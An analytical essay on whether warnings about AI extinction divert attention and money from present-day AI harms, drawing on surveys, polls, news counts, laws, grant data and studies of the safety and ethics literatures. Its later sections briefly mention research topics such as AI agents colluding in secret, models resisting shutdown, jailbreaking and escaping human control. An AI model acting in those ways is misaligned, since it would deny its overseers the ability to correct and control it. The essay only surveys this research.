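Worried researchers may be more willing to fill in a survey about the future of AI. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that many unconcerned researchers had never opened the survey. Self-selection can have a large effect. Kestin and Soares asked a Harvard audience a version of the AI Impacts question, and even before the talk the audience's median answer was ten times the researchers'. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but neither difference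 seems likely to explain so large a gap.

In *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (2025), Grace responds to the objection that differences in who chose to take part may have skewed the results. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents received about $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. In 2022 Grace sent some invitations with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's logo and some without, and saw no systematic difference in who replied.

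Her best evidence is that the median answer was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken part because they feared extinction.

This is a good defence of the 5% median but a weaker one of "half of AI researchers", because so many answers are close to the 10% threshold. If non-respondents were only slightly less worried than respondents, the true share could be well below half. A change of wording was enough to move the surveyed share from 51% to 38%.

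*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Campaigners can take this to mean that unworried experts have not studied the problem. But people who are already worried have more reason to study it, so it is unclear whether knowledge leads to concern or concern leads to knowledge.

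One objection in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, from January 2024, was that Grace and colleagues had left AI ethics conferences out of the venues they sampled. All six venues publish mainly technical work, so the "AI researchers" in headlines include few people who study discrimination or labour professionally. Critics also objected to the survey's funding. Grace replies that money for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please donors, and that she spent much of it on paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

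### Guesses about an unprecedented event

Even a perfectly representative survey would still be a collection of guesses. The philosopher Émile Torres, whom Breezy Scroll quoted on the 2023 results, said that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record", and research from 2012 had found experts' long-range predictions about AI no more accurate than other people's. Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable. Respondents disagree so widely that most must be far from the truth. Experts were also divided in a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). A quarter gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

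Revised forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys suggest that researchers had underestimated AI's abilities. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But researchers may still overestimate the chance that AI kills everyone, and nobody can check that forecast early enough for the result to be useful.

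People also estimate small probabilities poorly. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, one group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before estimating the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. If AI researchers are equally suggestible, a 5% answer might mean little more than that they consider extinction unlikely but possible.

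Grace doubts this. She argues that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers, even though they have had time to notice how rare most disasters are. As far as she knows, nobody has repeated the lightning result. These replies are reasonable, but they show only that respondents believe their estimates, which could still be badly wrong.

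Grace claims less for the surveys than campaigners do. She argues that a survey can refute the once common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She also argues that governments have to guess at a technology's dangers even when they decide to leave it alone, and she would rather they heard the guesses of people who know the field. She recommends treating the numbers as a reason to investigate the risk rather than acting on them directly.

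A larger sample measures researchers' beliefs more precisely, but it does not make those beliefs better founded. The 2,778 answers are also not separate pieces of evidence, because many of the respondents have read the same papers and heard the same arguments.

### What researchers worry about most

The same researchers are more concerned about nearer dangers. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% thought the use of AI to spread false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Majorities said the same of authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. Quoting only the survey's extinction figures leaves out harms that more of its respondents took seriously.

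O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and let them describe their worries in their own words. According to *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), by the anonymous technology site Intelligibberish, most wrote about subjects such as misinformation, jobs and surveillance, and 3% mentioned an AI apocalypse. Intelligibberish argues that Grace's survey questions steer people towards extreme outcomes by naming them. Responding to a similar complaint, Grace says that half of her respondents rated everyday risks before extinction came up. She also points out that only 4% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues contacted replied.

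The 3% and the 51% can both be accurate. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, so a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still name misinformation, because it is already happening. The title of the Intelligibberish article is therefore as misleading as the phrase "half of AI researchers", since the other 97% did not say they were unworried.

Experts have also rated both kinds of harm on the same scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks in rounds and could revise their views after seeing the group's. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment,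 and the centralisation of power.

Two or three of those five could appear on a critic's list of neglected harms. But "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and a single hurricane can cost that much. These results therefore cannot be compared directly with a 5% chance of extinction.

Researchers' views on policy may have hardened since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers could favour this because they worry about jobs or the concentration of power, even if they don't expect AI to kill people.

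### What the public fears

Public poll results vary at least as much with the question asked. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News, in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the 2026 poll that Jain described, 27% of voters thought extinction by AI was likely. Public fear is unlikely to have halved during a year of alarming news, so the difference probably comes from the wording and who took part.

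People rank extinction low when they compare it with other dangers of AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that in a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Seismic also took part in the message test that put existential risk last, so the two results are not fully independent. Both are consistent with the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which participants thought existential harm less likely than immediate harm.

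An October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC let people call several aims important at once. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm. Concern for workers was widespread even though Jacob Coxon's resignation had filled the news with talk of extinction a month earlier. This is evidence against the distraction hypothesis, but it does not refute it.

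In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were worried about jobs but hopeful about scientific advances. This position is closer to the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 than to the halt the Machine Intelligence Research Institute now demands.

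## Counts of searches, news stories, grants and laws

To see whether editors, legislators and funders gave present-day harms less attention when warnings of extinction became common, researchers have counted searches, news stories, grants and laws from that period. The experiments on readers could not show this.

Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, compiled several such counts in late 2023, after noticing that both sides were making their claims without data. He looked at new AI policies, Google searches, the Twitter followers of AI ethics advocates, grants to their organisations, and the history of environmentalism. He considered each kind of evidence weak, but thought that together they gave some reason to believe the warnings had not so far reduced attention or money for present-day harms. He disclosed that his own views were closer to those of people who work on existential risk.

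### Searches and followers

Searches for AI ethics advocates and their organisations mostly held steady or rose after the spring of 2023. This alone is weak evidence that talk of extinction drew no readers away from AI ethics. ChatGPT had made people curious about everything to do with AI, which could have raised searches for "algorithmic bias" even if some readers were being drawn away.

Grunewald tried to control for this common cause with a causal model, a set of assumptions about what influences what. He assumed that general interest in AI affects both interest in existential risk and interest in a topic such as algorithmic bias, and that interest in existential risk may also affect interest in that topic. He also assumed that any other influences on the three were independent of one another. If these assumptions hold, one can estimate how interest in existential risk affects searches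 for algorithmic bias by comparing times when general interest in AI was the same but interest in existential risk differed. He applied the model to Google data from January 2022 onwards.

He measured the effects in standard deviations. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations is modest, enough to take a topic from its median level of interest to about the 62nd percentile. These are eight of his 14 results:

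| Search topic | Estimated effect of a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk (95% interval) | Actual change after the spring 2023 warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
| AI Now Institute | 0.0 (−0.13 to 0.29) | +0.9 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 (−0.16 to 0.30) | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to 0.39) | +0.5 |
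| Timnit Gebru | +0.2 (−0.04 to 0.37) | +0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 (0.06 to 0.49) | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 (0.20 to 0.59) | −0.1 |

For ten of the 14 topics, the interval includes zero. Grunewald named copyright as the only topic that might have suffered, and he gave even that result little weight because many copyright searches have nothing to do with AI. But the interval for "AI ethics" is also entirely below zero, though the estimated effect is small. The two clear increases were for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded to campaign against biased software. Perhaps reporters who wrote about extinction asked critics for an opposing view, which would have made the critics better known without necessarily drawing readers' attention to the harms those critics study.

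As a check, Grunewald tested whether interest in existential risk raised searches for people known for warning about it. The model gave increases of 0.3 for Stuart Russell, 0.2 for Max Tegmark and 0.1 each for Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but a small fall for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Oddly, the estimate for Bender is larger than the one for Yudkowsky, who had just argued in Time magazine that AI development should be shut down. Grunewald accepts that the model is inaccurate and probably leaves out other common causes.

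A rise in searches for a subject does not show that warnings about existential risk took no attention from it. Searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations, but the model implies that they would have risen more without the interest in existential risk. Searches for autonomous weapons fell, but there is no sign in the model that the warnings caused the drop. The effect of the campaigns is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them, and nobody could observe a 2023 that had ChatGPT but no pause letter. Counts of news stories, laws and grants have the same limitation.

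AI ethics advocates also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring of 2023. Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Bender each had a sudden jump. All three had publicly disagreed with the warnings, so the gains may reflect interest in that dispute as much as in present-day harms.

Grunewald was less convinced by the comparison with environmentalism that people on his side of the debate sometimes make. They point out that nobody accuses people who warn of climate catastrophe of distracting the public from overfishing or habitat loss. He replied that very few environmentalists care only about immediate damage, so hardly anyone would complain. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and could well have lost attention to climate change. Exposure to it has fallen in richer countries over the past decade, but it might have fallen faster otherwise.

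### What the news covered

Counts of news stories come closer than search counts to measuring what people were told. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. They began with 1.2 million links that matched keywords such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition", and kept those from national news outlets with a known political leaning. Paywalls and dead links blocked most of these. The final sample had 42,853 articles from 27 countries, with over 40% from the United States.

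The three researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI and then summarise each harmful effect in one sentence. This produced summaries of 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles. GPT-4o then assigned each harm to a category. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because many articles mentioned several harms.

| Category | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
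|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, deception, election interference | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, hate speech, child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy, water, mining for hardware | 1.9% |

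Extinction appeared in about one in 14 of the articles that reported any harm, while economic harms appeared in a quarter and discrimination in 13%. These figures do not support critics who say that extinction dominated the news. Only about one article in 54 mentioned the environmental costs of AI, so critics who say that these costs go unreported were right about this period. Allaham and colleagues found the lack of environmental coverage perplexing, given how fiercely people argue about climate policy.

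It is not clear that extinction warnings caused the lack of coverage of environmental harm, which was rare even in left-leaning outlets. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk more than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles against 6.8%) and environmental harm less (0.7% against 2.4%). This pattern could arise if the warnings displaced environmental stories, but also if right-leaning outlets were less interested in the environment.

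Existential risk ranks fifth of six partly because of how the researchers grouped the harms. Before they used GPT-4o to categorise the harms, two of the researchers sorted 1,060 by hand into 30 narrower categories. Existential risk came eighth of the 30, with 38 examples, one more than discrimination and bias. Its relative position falls when discrimination is grouped with privacy, fundamental rights and criminal activity in a single large category.

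Allaham and colleagues also used the hand-sorted sample to measure GPT-4o's errors. Recall is the share of a category's true examples that the model finds, and precision is the share of the examples it puts in the category that belong there. The F1 score, which combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged only 0.60 across all the categories. The researchers therefore reported results only for the six of their 12 broad categories that had a recall of at least 0.70. They dropped the category for concentrated power, a central concern of the AI ethics community, because GPT-4o found only 27% of its examples.

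GPT-4o did better on existential risk, with a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.75. About a quarter of the harms it labelled existential were something else, so the 7.2% figure is probably a little too high. It made no mistakes on environmental harm, though the sample had only 18 examples. It did worst on sentences that described no harm, correctly labelling about five out of 97, so roughly 9% of the 47,731 "harms" may not be harms. The instructions printed in the paper's appendix define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently through a copying error, but the scores suggest that the category's name was enough for GPT-4o to sort most cases correctly.

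A more serious limitation is that the researchers pooled almost three years of news and did not report whether the share of stories about discrimination fell as the share about extinction rose. Their sample begins more than a year before the pause letter and ends almost two years before Jacob Coxon's resignation. They also did not record where each story appeared, although a front-page article will reach more people than one inside the paper.

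*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a later study by the same researchers, compared news coverage with research. It sorted harms from 12,385 articles in six countries into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 existing classifications of AI risks. GPT-4o was much more accurate with these categories, scoring 0.90. Misinformation was the category mentioned least often in the documents behind the repository, appearing in 46% of them, but it was more prominent in the news. Misuse by malicious people ranked third in the documents and second in the news. The researchers concluded that journalists emphasise tangible effects on society, while researchers often concentrate on technical failures and on how systems interact with society.

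The percentages are hard to compare because someone classifying risks tries to list them all, whereas a journalist usually tells one story. The later study also can't be used to update the earlier ranking of existential and environmental harm, because it groups environmental harm with inequality and job losses, and extinction with ordinary malfunctions. In that last category, American outlets on the left wrote about chatbots whose safeguards break easily, while those on the right wrote about AI that could wipe out humanity.

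### Summits and laws

Governments gave existential risk its most prominent place at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Of the four roundtables on risk, three covered subjects related to existential risk and one covered democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness. Grunewald counted this as some evidence that existential risk was crowding out other concerns. But he thought an international meeting was a natural place to discuss global dangers, just as a global environmental summit would discuss climate change before litter. The organisers had said in advance that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias, misinformation and job losses. That explanation is reasonable as long as ministers put comparable effort into those other processes.

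France did not keep this emphasis when it held the next full-scale summit in Paris in February 2025. It called the event the AI Action Summit and chose five themes, which were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance.

Grunewald gave more weight to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered both present-day harms and the dangers of advanced models. Buolamwini praised its breadth. Critics from the AI ethics side mostly said that the order would be hard to enforce or that it paid too little attention to how companies build AI systems, not that it overlooked present-day harms. Between June and November 2023, members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, election interference and the labelling of AI content. Because introducing a bill takes little of a legislature's time, these bills are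 better evidence of what members wanted to be seen doing than of what they worked on.

Most AI laws passed in 2025 addressed harms people had already suffered. The main federal one, the Take It Down Act, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy. Texas banned AI systems built with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or encourage self-harm.

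California passed laws on both kinds of danger in the same session. SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill on that subject the year before. SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. The European Union covers both kinds of danger in one statute, the AI Act, which bans practices such as social scoring and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

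A legislature that passes both kinds of law has not had to choose outright between them. But a list of statutes omits the bills that never got a hearing, where crowding out would have most of its effect. None of these laws deals mainly with data workers' pay or data centres' water use.

### Money and staff

Grunewald's figures on grants came from the Ford Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation, two of the main funders of AI ethics organisations. In August 2023, after the pause letter and the extinction statement, Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Its previous grant, in 2021, was $0.57 million over five years, so the yearly amount roughly quadrupled. Ford's yearly support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. MacArthur increased its support for AI for the People in 2023, but possibly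 before the warnings began.

Three organisations are a small sample, and foundations can take many months to decide on a grant. Grunewald concluded only that fundraising had not suffered the worst and quickest kind of harm.

He also cited a larger pledge. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) reported that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI that serves workers, consumers and marginalised people. Some of the work was about using AI to improve people's lives rather than about its harms. The foundations didn't say when they would spend the money, and not all of it was new. The MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* says they were "already investing" it, and the Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure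 AI Advances the Public Interest* describes the plan as building on years of investment. The pledge is therefore good evidence that this work still had wealthy supporters, but not that their giving increased.

In October 2025, ten foundations, six of which had joined the earlier pledge, committed $500 million to a five-year successor programme, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) presents it as an attempt to reduce the companies' control over the technology. The programme's priorities are democracy, education, culture, labour and security, but not the environment. Its section on labour deals with protecting people whose jobs AI may change, not those who label its data. Most of the money will go through the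 foundations' own programmes. Their shared fund had announced a little over $18 million by May 2026, including $8 million already awarded, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026).

Funding for AI safety has grown much faster. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation, the largest funder in the field, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. Its largest grant was $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

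Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, including Coefficient Giving. Their estimated giving totals about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Source of money | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 13 AI safety funders, 2025 | About $566 million | About $566 million |
| 13 AI safety funders, 2026 (expected) | About $1.85 billion | About $1.85 billion |
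| Ten foundations' pledge, 2023 | More than $200 million | No period given |
| Humanity AI, from 2025 | $500 million over five years | $100 million |

On these figures, AI safety funders expect to give more than 18 times as much in 2026 as Humanity AI will give in an average year. The true ratio is uncertain, partly because Manifund counts some money twice, when one funder gives to another, and partly because $250 million of the 2026 total is an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November. The foundation's programme also covers the effects of AI on young people, which many critics would call a present-day harm. The 13 funders do not include governments or AI companies' own safety teams. Humanity AI is also only one source of money for work on present-day harms. Trade unions, civil rights lawyers, universities and consumer regulators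 work on them too, often without a budget line that mentions AI. These omissions could change the ratio a great deal, but among private donors who give specifically because of AI, catastrophic risk clearly receives more.

The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly than the funding. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked on it full-time in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. One reader thought this was far too low because it left out dozens of organisations. 80,000 Hours gives a figure of a few thousand for people working across all major AI risks.

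The main shortage is now of staff. In *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*, an employee of Coefficient Giving estimates that each new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that person the money would usually go unspent. The estimate comes from a job advertisement, where an employer is bound to stress its need for applicants. But Coefficient Giving also names staff time as the main limit on its work, and says the field has more promising projects than people to carry them out.

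Donors therefore no longer neglect catastrophic risk compared with present-day harms. The Center for AI Safety's description of its field as "highly neglected" was easier to defend in 2022. Coefficient Giving alone now spends about six times what it did in 2024, which lowers the field's neglectedness score in 80,000 Hours' formula. An extra researcher or grantmaker may still add a good deal. Campaigners can also argue that even $1.85 billion is very little to spend on preventing human extinction, though that depends on how likely extinction is.

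Groups that work on AI's present-day harms were short of money before warnings about AI risk became prominent, so their shortage does not by itself show that AI risk work took funding from them. The European AI & Society Fund's *Funding landscape review* (2023) found that even well-known organisations such as AlgorithmWatch had fairly small budgets, and that many of the groups the fund supported would have to cut back or stop their AI work without further grants. The review used financial data from February 2023, a month before the pause letter.

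The two kinds of work also have mostly different donors. None of the ten foundations behind Humanity AI is among the 13 funders on Manifund's list, so there is no sign that a foundation moved its grants from one to the other. Coefficient Giving has not cut its support for the world's poor to pay for its AI work either. It was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities, although it called that increase a one-off (The Next Web, 2026). This is some evidence against Richards and colleagues' fear that attention to extinction would draw resources from urgent problems outside AI.

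New donations could still crowd out research on present-day harms. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a possible wave of new donations to the fields it works in, and wants AI safety organisations to be ready to use them. If the warnings lead some of those donors to fund AI safety instead of research on biased software or the conditions of data workers, that research will lose money even though no foundation has cut a grant.

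## Studies of the research literature on AI safety and AI ethics

If donors paid for AI safety research instead of research on biased software or data work, publications would eventually reflect the change. AI safety and AI ethics researchers would rarely write papers together or discuss each other's arguments if they ignored each other, but would publish joint papers and shared proposals if they cooperated. Rivalry might lead them to attack each other's work in papers, or cause one kind of research to shrink as the other expands.

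### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. Four cover machine learning, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or safety. They kept 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from a total of 102,329.

The search for these papers used 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". Keywords alone matched too many irrelevant papers, so a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each paper by whether its title and abstract were mainly about safety or ethics. Two people checked 120 of these classifications, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

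Roytburg and Miller used the model only to decide which papers to keep in the sample. They then classified the papers by counting keywords. Papers with only safety keywords were labeled pure safety, those with only ethics keywords were labeled pure ethics, and the 609 with both were labeled mixed. They scored each author the same way, combining the results from all of that person's papers.

Their main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it means the share of co-authorship links that join two people on the same side. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% among links involving a safety author and 68.2% among links involving an ethics author. Together, the three percentages imply this division:

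| Co-authorship link | Number per 1,000 links |
|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 469 |
| Two ethics authors | 362 |
| One safety author and one ethics author | 169 |

If authors had chosen co-authors without regard to side, about half of the co-authorship links would have joined two people on the same side. The separation is therefore large, but the 83.1% figure probably exaggerates it. Roytburg and Miller describe the same-side links as joining authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers were mixed. Under their scoring, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because the paper would have given both of them the same keywords. Every link between the sides must therefore involve at least one mixed author whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one side.

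The scoring also builds in some homophily, because two people who write a safety paper together both gain safety keywords from it and so look alike. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had randomly shuffled the researchers' labels, but those networks lack this effect, so the comparison does not correct for it. They also did not examine another pair of neighbouring subjects, such as computer vision and language processing, whose researchers may be just as separate.

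Other errors make the communities look closer than they are. The safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", so a study of gender bias that mentions validation can count as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the communities depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two communities. But the figure was 52.9% when they assigned authors to the communities at random, so most of this concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors rather than from the divide between the communities.

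The separation also looks less stark when measured by chains of co-authors. Five or fewer co-author links connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are that close. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of two closed groups.

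### Whether the papers discuss each other

Researchers can read each other's work closely without writing papers together, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what 3,555 AI safety and AI ethics papers said about the other field. They released their study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, in March 2026 and later revised it. They took the ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Safety has no equivalent peer-reviewed conference, so they combined papers from an earlier review with work by individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

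They distinguish four kinds of engagement. In radical confrontation, researchers mainly try to discredit the other field. In compartmentalised coexistence, they acknowledge its concerns but avoid the disagreements. In critical bridging, they discuss the disagreements openly and look for problems to work on together. Disengagement means leaving the other field's positions alone, and 95.4% of the papers did this. The remaining 163 divide as follows:

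| Kind of engagement | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| All three | 71 | 92 | 163 |

Among papers that engaged with the other field, 37% of ethics papers were confrontational, compared with 7% of safety papers. This is possibly because the distraction hypothesis is a complaint about the safety community, so anyone who argues for it has to discuss that community, while a safety researcher can mention fairness without objecting to it. Even so, the 26 confrontational ethics papers were about 1.5% of the ethics sample, so the angry replies to the pause letter were not typical of what ethics researchers publish at their conferences.

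A language model did this sorting. It read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on engagement, meaning how directly the paper discussed the other field's positions, and on integration, meaning how far it brought the concerns of both fields together. For example, confrontation combines high engagement with low integration, while bridging is high on both.

Under the scoring instructions, a paper that only used the other field's methods or topics scored 1 for engagement. An ethics paper on alignment techniques would therefore count as disengaged if it never discussed AI safety as a field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh first described disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper could get the same score because the other field was irrelevant to its topic. Someone writing about mislabelled training images, for example, has little reason to mention the dispute.

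To check the model, a person independently scored 272 papers. The two sets of scores had a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These figures are respectable but leave room for error, which matters most for the small categories. If the model was wrong about just 1% of the 3,392 papers it classed as disengaged, it missed 34 papers that engaged with the other field, more than the total it found in confrontation. Such errors would not change the finding that most papers ignore the dispute, but they might change the exact balance between confrontation and bridging.

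The sample also leaves out blog posts and social media, where much of the dispute takes place. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", an approach that brings social science into safety research, because they found the term's scope unclear. That approach probably includes a good deal of work connecting AI safety and AI ethics.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, object to sorting people into "safety" and "ethics" camps. They argue that the stereotypes overlap, hide disagreements within each group and omit many people. They also consider the names misleading, because using "safety" only for extinction implies that biased policing is not a safety matter for the people it affects, and because longtermism is itself a position in ethics. They still find real differences, especially over how likely an AI system is to escape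 human control, but think that sorting people this way makes conflict worse by leaving fewer people whom both groups trust.

### Shared and separate problems

For a separate part of their study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the subjects of the two literatures. One of them read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three risks from a long list. Nobody checked these labels independently. They found seven areas that both fields study, usually from different angles:

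| Shared problem | Typical concern in ethics | Typical concern in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining AI decisions | Whether affected people can understand and act on an explanation | How a model's internal workings produce its behaviour |
| Misunderstood requirements | Poor communication with users, and biases that emerge in use | Systems built to the wrong specification |
| Benchmarks and reproducibility | Whether tests capture fair outcomes | Whether tests capture reliability and dangerous abilities |
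| Weak governance | Who is liable for harm | Whether a system stays reliable throughout its life |
| Unclear sources of data | Copyright, and illegal or abusive material | What a model memorises and how well it generalises |
| Data that changes over time | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |
| Malicious use | Immoral commands, and more recently jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) | Jailbreaking and poisoned training data |

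Work on one field's version of a problem does not always help with the other's. A person refused a loan needs to know what to change before applying again, and a diagram of the model's internal circuits won't show that. A safeguard against one harm can also worsen another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a 2021 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who noted that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups.

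Only ethics researchers paid much attention to the surveillance of workers by software, data collection without consent, unequal climate effects, and recourse, meaning a person's ability to challenge an automated decision. Safety researchers did almost all the work on AI that improves itself, secret collusion between AI agents, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer.

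The ethics field also neglects some subjects. Among roughly 1,770 ethics papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh applied the label for biased automated decisions 843 times and the one for abuse of data workers 16 times. They applied environmental labels 35 times in total, so at most 2% of the papers had one. The environment's share of news stories about AI harms is similar. Labour came up a little more often in papers on remedies, 59 of which covered the conditions of data workers and others in similar jobs. Ethics researchers, like campaigners, evidently write little about these harms, and it would be hard to blame extinction warnings for the gaps in the ethics literature, since it hardly mentions such warnings.

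When researchers did engage with the other field, they seldom rejected its concerns outright. A language model identified 1,254 positions on particular risks and remedies in the 163 papers, and classed 71% as endorsements, 26% as qualified and just over 1% as opposed, though nobody checked this coding against a human reader's. Safety papers have also grown more similar in wording to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the two fields may be converging, but caution that AI writing tools could instead be making all scientific prose more alike.

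### Safety research on ordinary failures

In their review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tested the assumption, which critics sometimes make, that AI safety research is research on extinction. On 1 November 2023, they searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work. They also followed references from 11 influential papers, then read the results and selected 383 papers.

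The study sorted the papers it reviewed into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that fails when a picture is blurred or the training labels are wrong. Other groups covered deliberate attacks on a model, poor monitoring, and learning systems that try dangerous actions while exploring. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included a few papers on existential risk. Kasirzadeh writes in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) that only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and that about two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete remedy.

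The search terms partly explain this result. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" matches many ordinary engineering papers. They included few preprints and left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, the online forums where people who fear extinction discuss much of their work. The later sample, which drew heavily on safety organisations, had more papers on subjects such as systems that resist being shut down (34), but its most common label was still "suboptimal modeling choices", with 282 papers.

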